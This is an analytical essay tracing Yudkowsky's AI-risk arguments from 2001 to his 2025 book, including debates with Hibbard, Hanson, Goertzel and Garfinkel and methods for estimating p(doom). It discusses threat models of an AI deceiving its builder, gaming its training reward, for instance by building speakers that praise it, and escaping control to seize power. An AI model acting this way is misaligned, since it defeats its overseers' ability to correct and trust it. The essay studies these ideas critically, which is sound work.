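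One LessWrong reader called the Institute's effort to produce rationalists a possible case of "mission creep", since its mission had been to design and code a Friendly AI. Another complained that the Institute was attempting one impossible task, making people much more rational, as preparation for a second. Both readers assumed that the Institute already had people who could build a Friendly AI, but Yudkowsky thought it had no one who could, himself included.

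A more suspicious reading is that Yudkowsky taught these lessons to prepare readers to accept his views on AI. Parts of his interview with Horgan fit this reading. Asked whether he might become a superintelligent cyborg, Yudkowsky explained the conjunction fallacy and then asked why Horgan had added the cyborg detail. He called understanding the fallacy the *pons asinorum* of serious futurism, after the early proof in Euclid that supposedly separated capable students from the rest. People who accept this have to learn his rules before joining the discussion. But the same objection applies equally to detailed predictions of an AI disaster, so the fallacy is a strange thing to teach for someone who only wants to win converts.

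This reading also fits the dates poorly, at least for the early years. Yudkowsky's own theories were the first to fail the stricter standard, and after he threw them out, he had no replacement to recruit anyone to. Thinking harder about AI had led him to abandon years of work and a comfortable belief that there was nothing to worry about.

Horgan had called the Singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy that distracts people from problems such as war and climate change. Yudkowsky replied that nobody can forecast what AI will do by psychoanalysing the people who talk about it. Some people will be escapists whether or not machines can improve themselves, so finding an escapist is weak evidence either way. This is a good answer to a claim about machines, but it doesn't explain why Yudkowsky wrote what he did, which is a question about his motives. Horgan may also be right that some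 readers enjoyed the escape, which the documents can't rule out.

Readers could apply Yudkowsky's lessons without taking an interest in AI, whatever he intended. His friend's May 2007 blog post, *Heuristics and Biases*, summarises the biases chapter at length without mentioning AI risk. It applies the chapter to salary negotiations, where the first offer can act as an anchor, and to start-ups, where investors have to remember that a company needs many things to go right and can fail if one goes badly wrong. Of the three people who commented, one recommended another book on decision-making, and another was halfway through Taleb's *Fooled by Randomness*.

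## What changed in the way AI risk was argued?

Yudkowsky (2006) returned to the subject of *Creating Friendly AI* in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, the chapter on AI that he wrote alongside the one on biases.

In 2001 Yudkowsky had promised to describe the "design features and cognitive architecture" that would make an AI benevolent, but the AI chapter offers no design. It opens by claiming that by far the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. Researchers might build a powerful AI from methods that happen to work, without knowing why, and then have equally poor grounds for expecting it to be friendly. Yudkowsky thought not knowing how to build a friendly AI wasn't deadly in itself, as long as the builders knew they didn't know.

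By then, Yudkowsky had largely given up on his own design. In a June 2006 email, he couldn't think of any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he still considered correct, except perhaps a standard result about the value of information. He still stood by some of its criticisms of other people's methods, and remarked that it is "far easier to say what is wrong than what is right". His new claim was easier to defend than the old one but less useful to a builder, who could learn from it not to trust her plan but not what to build instead.

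### Errors of thought come first

AI researchers had a reputation for making huge promises and failing to keep them. Yudkowsky attributed this to how easily people think they know far more about AI than they do. He didn't think the difficulty of AI explained it, because astronomers have no reputation for promising to make stars out of hydrogen, which is also difficult.

His first example was *anthropomorphism*, the habit of expecting humanlike traits in things that aren't human, which he explained by evolution. Suppose a complex organ needs ten genes, and each gene is carried by half the population. Only 1 animal in 1,024 will have all ten, so the organ can't spread until the genes it depends on are nearly universal. Humans therefore share the same basic mental machinery and can predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place, but this doesn't work when the other mind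 isn't human.

He supported this with a 1996 experiment by Barrett and Keil. People who said that God could attend to many things at once often retold stories as if God had dealt with them one at a time. Another group read the same stories about a computer called Uncomp, which had sensors covering every square centimetre of the Earth. They also made the computer too human, though less so than the first group made God. This is good evidence that people can slip into a picture they consciously reject. But the experiment tested how people understand and retell stories, whereas an engineer has a design she can check.

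Another of his examples comes from the covers of old science-fiction magazines, which showed insect-like aliens carrying off women in torn dresses. An artist might defend such a cover by saying that an advanced alien would notice how soft human skin is and re-engineer itself to like it. But an alien that likes hard shells would have no reason to want that change, so the artist is still assuming that the alien starts with a human preference.

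Yudkowsky had written about anthropomorphism before. *Creating Friendly AI* discussed how the psychology of AIs might differ from that of humans, and the short article *What is Friendly AI?* (2001) had a section on going from humans to "minds in general". By 2006 he had moved the subject to the start of his argument and supported it with psychology and evolutionary biology.

He also used history as support. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine". Nine years later, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago added layers to a pile of uranium and graphite until it sustained a chain reaction. In such a pile, each split atom causes k more to split on average. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI's improvements to itself might work in the same way. If k is 0.9994, one improvement leads to a total of

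1 / (1 − 0.9994) ≈ 1,667

improvements, and then the process dies out. If k is 1.0006, it keeps growing. This shows how slow, steady work could lead to a sudden leap. It doesn't show that k for AI would ever reach 1, or that it would stay there as the easy improvements ran out.

### Opponents and dates

When Yudkowsky circulated *Creating Friendly AI* in April 2001, he asked readers to check an indexed list of questions before commenting, since he might already have answered theirs. His later chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", groups objections by the mistake behind them. In the "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake", someone reasons that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of them, without considering whether it would want to bake them. Yudkowsky found the same gap in arguments that AI will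 wipe out humanity or cure diseases because it could.

He also found this error in the objection that Friendly AI is impossible because a powerful AI could rewrite any constraint in its own code. He answered that he wouldn't swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently doesn't want people to die. This is a good reply because the reason holds even without naming the error. But the argument only helps once an AI has the right goals, and the chapter doesn't explain how to give it those goals.

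Yudkowsky's forecasts changed most. In the biases chapter he recalled having said that there was a 90 per cent chance of someone developing AI between 2005 and 2025, with the peak in 2018. He now called this "complete gibberish" and asked where he had even got the numbers. He withdrew the forecast because he had no way of deriving one so precise. It had not yet failed, since almost all of the 20 years still lay ahead. If we judge that the kind of AI he meant had not arrived by the end of 2025, someone who had kept to the forecast would score −3.3 bits on his logarithmic rule, compared with −1 for someone who had said 50 per cent.

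In the AI chapter, Yudkowsky gives no date for AI and declines to offer "narrow confidence intervals" on how fast an AI would improve. But he wrote that large jumps in intelligence struck him as probable. By the standard of his own 2005 essay, this prediction is vague, because "probable" could mean anything from 51 to 99 per cent and nobody can score it.

### Hibbard and the smiling machines

The editors of *Global Catastrophic Risks* asked Yudkowsky to quote specific people who held the views he criticised. Yudkowsky explained that most of them had only stated those views in conversation or in quick emails, which people don't expect to be judged like published papers. But Bill Hibbard, who in 2003 had accused the Singularity Institute of ignoring politics, had published his views in a peer-reviewed journal.

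In 2001, Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then permanently build what those machines learned into more intelligent machines as their emotional values, so that they would be rewarded when people were happy and punished when people were unhappy.

Yudkowsky replied in the chapter with a US Army story that he admitted might not be true. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then classified another 100 photographs correctly, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence with Hibbard's values might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley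 faces.

Hibbard objected that he had never proposed using a network like the Army's, and that a superintelligence would easily tell a smiley face from a person. He had changed his plan in 2004 so that the machine would keep learning what happiness is from people's agreement. He told Yudkowsky, "you are not demonstrating a general problem", and said that the examples failed for trivial reasons. He asked whether Yudkowsky thought *reinforcement learning*, or learning from rewards, must always fail to produce intelligence or always fail to produce friendliness.

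On 12 June, Yudkowsky answered that he was talking about friendliness, and that telling two things apart is different from sorting them the way the programmer wants. Suppose the training examples are three human smiles, labelled "plus", and twelve dogs, cats, boats and cars, labelled "minus". The AI later meets 18 new things, including two human smiles and three molecular smiley faces. The rules "human smiles are plus" and "anything shaped like a smile is plus" both fit the training labels perfectly, but only the second would label the molecular smiley faces "plus".

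In Bayesian terms, both rules gave the training labels a probability of 1, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and training doesn't change their prior odds. The 18 new things can be sorted in 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways, and the old labels alone rule out none of them. The AI has to get the extra information from somewhere, such as its starting assumptions, and a faster computer doesn't provide it. Yudkowsky said that a network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake with the tanks.

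Yudkowsky explained this general problem much better in the email than in the chapter. Three days later, Hibbard replied that people agree very widely about what counts as human, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI would learn this if it were rewarded for agreeing with them. He thought it inconsistent to imagine an AI clever enough to rule the world but unable to recognise a person. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) repeated the objection and said the inconsistency showed Yudkowsky's "preference for drama over reason". Yudkowsky quoted that line when he retold the story in *Magical Categories*.

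Hibbard was right that an intelligent AI would know the difference between a person smiling and a drawing of a smile, which today's language models can easily explain. But an AI can know what its makers meant and still pursue whatever its training rewarded. Rewarding agreement doesn't remove this gap, because the AI might build tiny speakers that say "Yes! Good job!", a problem Yudkowsky had already raised.

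A young AI can't fill the galaxy with smiley faces or speakers, so its trainers can't correct it for doing so. By the time it has that ability, it may be too powerful to correct. Hibbard's plan could therefore fail in a way that tests would miss, but this doesn't answer his question, which was whether every such plan will fail. The possibility of such a failure may be reason enough not to build a superintelligence on his plan, but it isn't enough to support a forecast of catastrophe.

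### Hanson asks about past growth

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how suddenly AI would transform the world. In Yudkowsky's typical scenario, which he summed up as "a brain in a box in a basement", a small programming team has a few deep insights and writes an AI able to reprogram itself. When Hanson pressed him on the size of the jump, Yudkowsky suggested that economic output might plausibly rise by a factor of 10²⁰ in little more than a week.

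Hanson estimated that the human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 1,000 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after industry arrived. Each change sped up growth by a factor of about 60 to 250. Another change of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

Hanson's fastest case would be an astonishing change, but it is about 200 times slower than the one Yudkowsky described. Yudkowsky's 10²⁰-fold rise in a week is about 66 doublings, or one every two and a half hours.

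Hanson was using a remedy from bias research. Kahneman had recommended that people counter the planning fallacy by taking the "outside view", which means ignoring the details of their own project and asking how similar ones turned out. The conjunction rule also counted against Yudkowsky's scenario, which required four details to all be right: a small team, a few insights, a modest computer and a sudden leap.

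Hanson's outside view has a weakness, because he had only two earlier changes to learn from and had to assume that AI belonged with them. Yudkowsky preferred other comparisons. A person's genetic information fits in less than a gigabyte, natural selection is a simple process that produced the human mind, and small differences in brain design seem to separate humans from chimpanzees. These facts suggest that a compact program could be very intelligent, but they are weak evidence of how quickly a small team could find one or how that would affect the economy.

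Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, judges these reasons far too weak for such an extreme forecast. He adds that huge amounts of computing power and data have been central to recent progress, which fits Hanson's side better, though Hanson didn't foresee today's methods either. This is evidence against the idea that a small team could build a powerful AI in a basement, but it leaves open how fast an AI might improve once it does most of the research on its successor, whoever owns the computers.

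### Goertzel looks for the argument

In 2003, Goertzel asked Yudkowsky for at least a rough probability that a selfish AI would fool its builder. He was still unsatisfied when he wrote *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010). He accepted that advanced AI might threaten humanity's existence, but not the "Scary Idea", the Institute's stronger claim that building it without a proof of Friendliness would probably end in disaster. He remarked on the Institute community's intense interest in rationality, but said he had "not yet seen a clear logical argument" for this claim, even though he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject.

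Goertzel put the argument together himself. In his version, if someone builds an advanced AI whose design isn't provably Friendly, it will probably improve itself very rapidly. The resulting superhuman mind will probably come from the vast majority of possible designs, which don't fit human values well enough to keep people happy or even alive. Goertzel thought the conclusion followed from the premises, but he rejected the premises.

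The last premise is the easiest to question, because engineers don't choose a mind at random from all possible minds. Bridges that would collapse vastly outnumber bridges that would stand, but we can infer little from this about the next one an engineer builds. The AI chapter had warned against making predictions about "AIs" in general, since the space of possible minds is so large. To defend the premise, the Institute needed to show that the ways people actually build AI tend to miss the target, and the smiley-face argument was a start on this.

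The Institute did publish a short statement of its case, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues. It begins with the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 proposal that a machine able to improve itself would leave human intelligence far behind. The statement therefore relies on rapid self-improvement, which was also in Goertzel's version of the case and was one of the premises he rejected.

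### A forecaster's record

Yudkowsky had taught people to ask how often a confident forecaster turns out to be right. Garfinkel asked this about Yudkowsky himself, after he began saying that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. These are some of the cases he collected:

- In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected people to misuse it with catastrophic results.
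- In 2001 he expected his own small team's AI to surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- Also in 2001, the Institute announced a programming language called Flare for building AI, and claimed that it would solve problems no other language realistically could.
- In the early 2010s he put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 50 per cent, when the arguments for it still had large gaps.

Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked, and later admitted that they were the first that came to mind and didn't adequately support his conclusion about how far to trust Yudkowsky. A fair test would include all of a forecaster's predictions. Someone who makes 100 predictions with 80 per cent confidence should get about 20 wrong, so we couldn't judge her calibration from a list of six bad ones. One critic added that people with clean records have often never said anything bold. Yudkowsky also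 asks readers on his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person.

This defence can justify reading an original thinker even if many of his forecasts fail. But a reader who wants to know whether the risk is 5 per cent or 99 needs a well-calibrated forecaster, and originality doesn't guarantee that. The mistakes in Garfinkel's cases also lean in the same direction, towards expecting dramatic change soon.

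Garfinkel went too far in one respect when he wrote that, as far as he knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these mistakes into account. In the biases chapter, Yudkowsky did so for a very similar mistake, withdrawing a confident forecast of when AI would arrive and calling the method behind it worthless. It would be fairer to say that Yudkowsky became cautious about dates and later extremely confident about the outcome.

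### Does naming a bias answer an argument?

A writer who explains why his opponents are biased can easily neglect to answer their arguments. The biases chapter had warned against this, but Yudkowsky and Hibbard both did it in the 2006 exchange, with remarks that had no bearing on how a machine would classify smiles. Yudkowsky said Hibbard was just putting himself into the superintelligence's shoes, and Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of caring more about dramatic effect than about truth.

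We can test such a remark by deleting it and seeing what argument is left. Without the phrase "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake", the murder pill example in the AI chapter still shows why being able to change a goal doesn't imply wanting to. The discussion of the magazine cover also holds up without the word "anthropomorphism", because the alien still has no reason to change its tastes.

The chapter's argument about neural networks is weaker. Yudkowsky wrote that some early researchers had believed that layered networks, trained by a standard method called backpropagation, would be "intelligent". He suspected wishful thinking and compared them to alchemists trying to turn lead into gold, but he gave no calculation showing that the networks couldn't work. Today's language models are layered networks trained with backpropagation, and they can do much of what people then meant by intelligence.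 The researchers may well have been thinking wishfully, but suspecting this didn't help Yudkowsky predict what the networks could do.

But the comparison with alchemy was partly right, because engineers still can't fully explain why the networks work. His diagnosis has held up much less well than his warning about people who trust an AI they built without understanding it.

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) takes diagnosis further. He sorts doubts about AI risk into types, compares them with other kinds of scientific scepticism, analyses their root causes and suggests ways to reduce them, at least among AI researchers. Sorting doubts can help people answer them, but looking for the cause of a doubt in order to reduce the doubt makes most sense if we already know it is mistaken. Suppose a researcher doubts the risk because her salary depends on AI. Her motive is a reason to give her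 opinion less weight, but any argument she has given still needs an answer.

### Stating a probability of doom

People who worry about AI now often state their "p(doom)", the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. Yudkowsky's rose from about 50 per cent in the early 2010s to nearly 100 per cent by 2022, while some others who took the risk seriously gave figures near 5 per cent.

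Stating a number is useful because two people who both call the risk "serious" may discover that one means 5 per cent and the other 95. Garfinkel also thought that an exaggerated figure could do harm by drawing attention away from other risks and frightening people more than the evidence justified.

But people who give the same probability of doom may mean different things by it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that anyone will build a superintelligence this century, and a 90 per cent chance of doom if they do. She can truthfully say "90 per cent" or "45 per cent", depending on whether she assumes that someone builds it. To be understood, she has to state that assumption, what counts as doom, and by what date.

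If a forecast of extinction has a deadline, survival past that date gives some evidence of how good the forecast was. Suppose one forecaster gives a 5 per cent chance of extinction by 2040 and another gives 99 per cent. If people are alive in 2040, the likelihood ratio favours the first forecaster by 95 to 1, because the first gave survival a probability of 0.95 and the second gave it 0.01. But most such estimates, like Bostrom's in 2002, have no deadline.

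Yudkowsky's question about where his old numbers had come from also applies to p(doom) estimates, because people still have no standard method for deriving them.

### How many things have to go wrong?

One way to derive a number is to divide the catastrophe into steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in a 2021 report called *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He estimated the probability of each step by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

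| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the AIs in use seek power in very harmful ways | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
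| This counts as an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He therefore estimated the risk at about 5 per cent, and later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. The main advantage of this method is that critics can point to the step they disagree with.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Institute, argued in 2022 that this kind of breakdown has things the wrong way round. In his view, disaster is what happens by default, and many separate things have to go right to avoid it. Researchers have to find a way to make AI safe, for example, and the companies that build it have to use what they find. If there were five such conditions and each had a 60 per cent chance once the earlier ones were met, the chance of safety would be

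0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08

and the chance of catastrophe would be 92 per cent.

The biases chapter's warning about how people misjudge such chains of events applies to both sides' lists, so it can't settle the dispute. The probabilities of catastrophe and safety must add up to 100 per cent, so nobody can accept both sets of numbers. At least one list must contain wrong estimates or leave out other routes to the outcome.

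Yudkowsky had a more specific objection to long lists, which he called the "multiple-stage fallacy". In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver described six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. At 50 per cent each, his chance was about 2 per cent, but he won. A candidate who survives the first three stages has shown that he is stronger than people thought, so his chances at the fourth should be well above 50 per cent, but people tend to keep giving moderate figures. If each of Carlsmith's six steps had a probability of 90 per cent, the combined probability would be 53 per cent instead of 5.

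Carlsmith made each estimate conditional on the earlier steps, so he didn't make the mistake in its simplest form. The objection also applies to Soares's side. If researchers find a way to make AI safe, that would show the problem was easier than many people feared, which may make the remaining conditions more likely too.

The two men's underlying disagreement is about what happens if people build very capable AI in the ordinary way, without unusual precautions. Someone who expects such AI to be mostly harmless will ask for a detailed account of how it becomes deadly, while a person who expects it to be deadly will ask exactly what would prevent that. They can use probability theory to find where they differ, but they need evidence about AI to decide who is right.

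### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The title is a conditional claim with no date, so it avoids the kind of forecast that Yudkowsky withdrew in 2006. They think it is hard to predict when superintelligence will arrive but easy to predict the outcome if people build it with anything like current methods. The AI chapter had made a similar distinction with the example of a friend driving you to the airport through a strange city, where you can't predict his turns but know you will end up at the airport.

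In that example, you know where your friend wants to go. The book argues that we don't know what a superintelligence would want, and that the result would be deadly anyway. Engineers grow modern AIs by training them and don't choose their goals directly. Training that rewards one thing can produce a preference for something else. Evolution, for example, rewarded our ancestors for eating energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sweeteners with almost no energy in them. A superintelligence with strange preferences would want to use the Earth's resources in ways that left no room for people, and humanity would lose any fight over them.

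The sweetener example plays the same role as the smiley faces did in 2006, and Hibbard's complaint applies again. One case in which training missed its target shows that this can happen, but the book's conclusion that *everyone* dies requires training to miss badly every time and nobody to notice until it is too late. There is more evidence now than Yudkowsky had in 2006, because researchers can study trained systems that behave in ways their makers didn't intend. But those systems are weaker than the ones the book is about, and people disagree about how much can be learned from them.

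The middle of the book is a detailed story about an AI called Sable that escapes human control. By the conjunction rule, each added detail makes that exact story less likely, and the book warns readers that real events would go differently. The story can still make the general danger feel more probable than the argument supports. Yudkowsky had made the same complaint about people who cited *The Terminator*.

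The book relies on mechanisms and analogies far more than on Bayes' theorem or experiments on bias. Its policy proposal is also very different from what Yudkowsky wanted in 2001, when he posted a table of contents that marked regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign. In 2006 he thought that limits on supercomputers would do little good, but said he wouldn't spend much effort fighting them. He and Soares now want governments to agree to stop the development of superintelligence worldwide.

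A former member of the same mailing list recommended Goertzel's rebuttal to the current list. *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong* (Clark, 2025) quotes Goertzel as agreeing that nobody can be certain that advanced AI won't cause human extinction, but calling the leap from uncertainty to "everybody dies" a "tremendous failure of imagination". Yudkowsky had used the last three words in 2006 about people who thought that a very fast mind would be harmless if it had to rely on slow human hands. In both cases the phrase only describes the opponent, but Yudkowsky followed it with an account of how such a mind might build faster tools. Readers of Goertzel's rebuttal should look for an equally specific account of how training could give an AI goals that people can live with.
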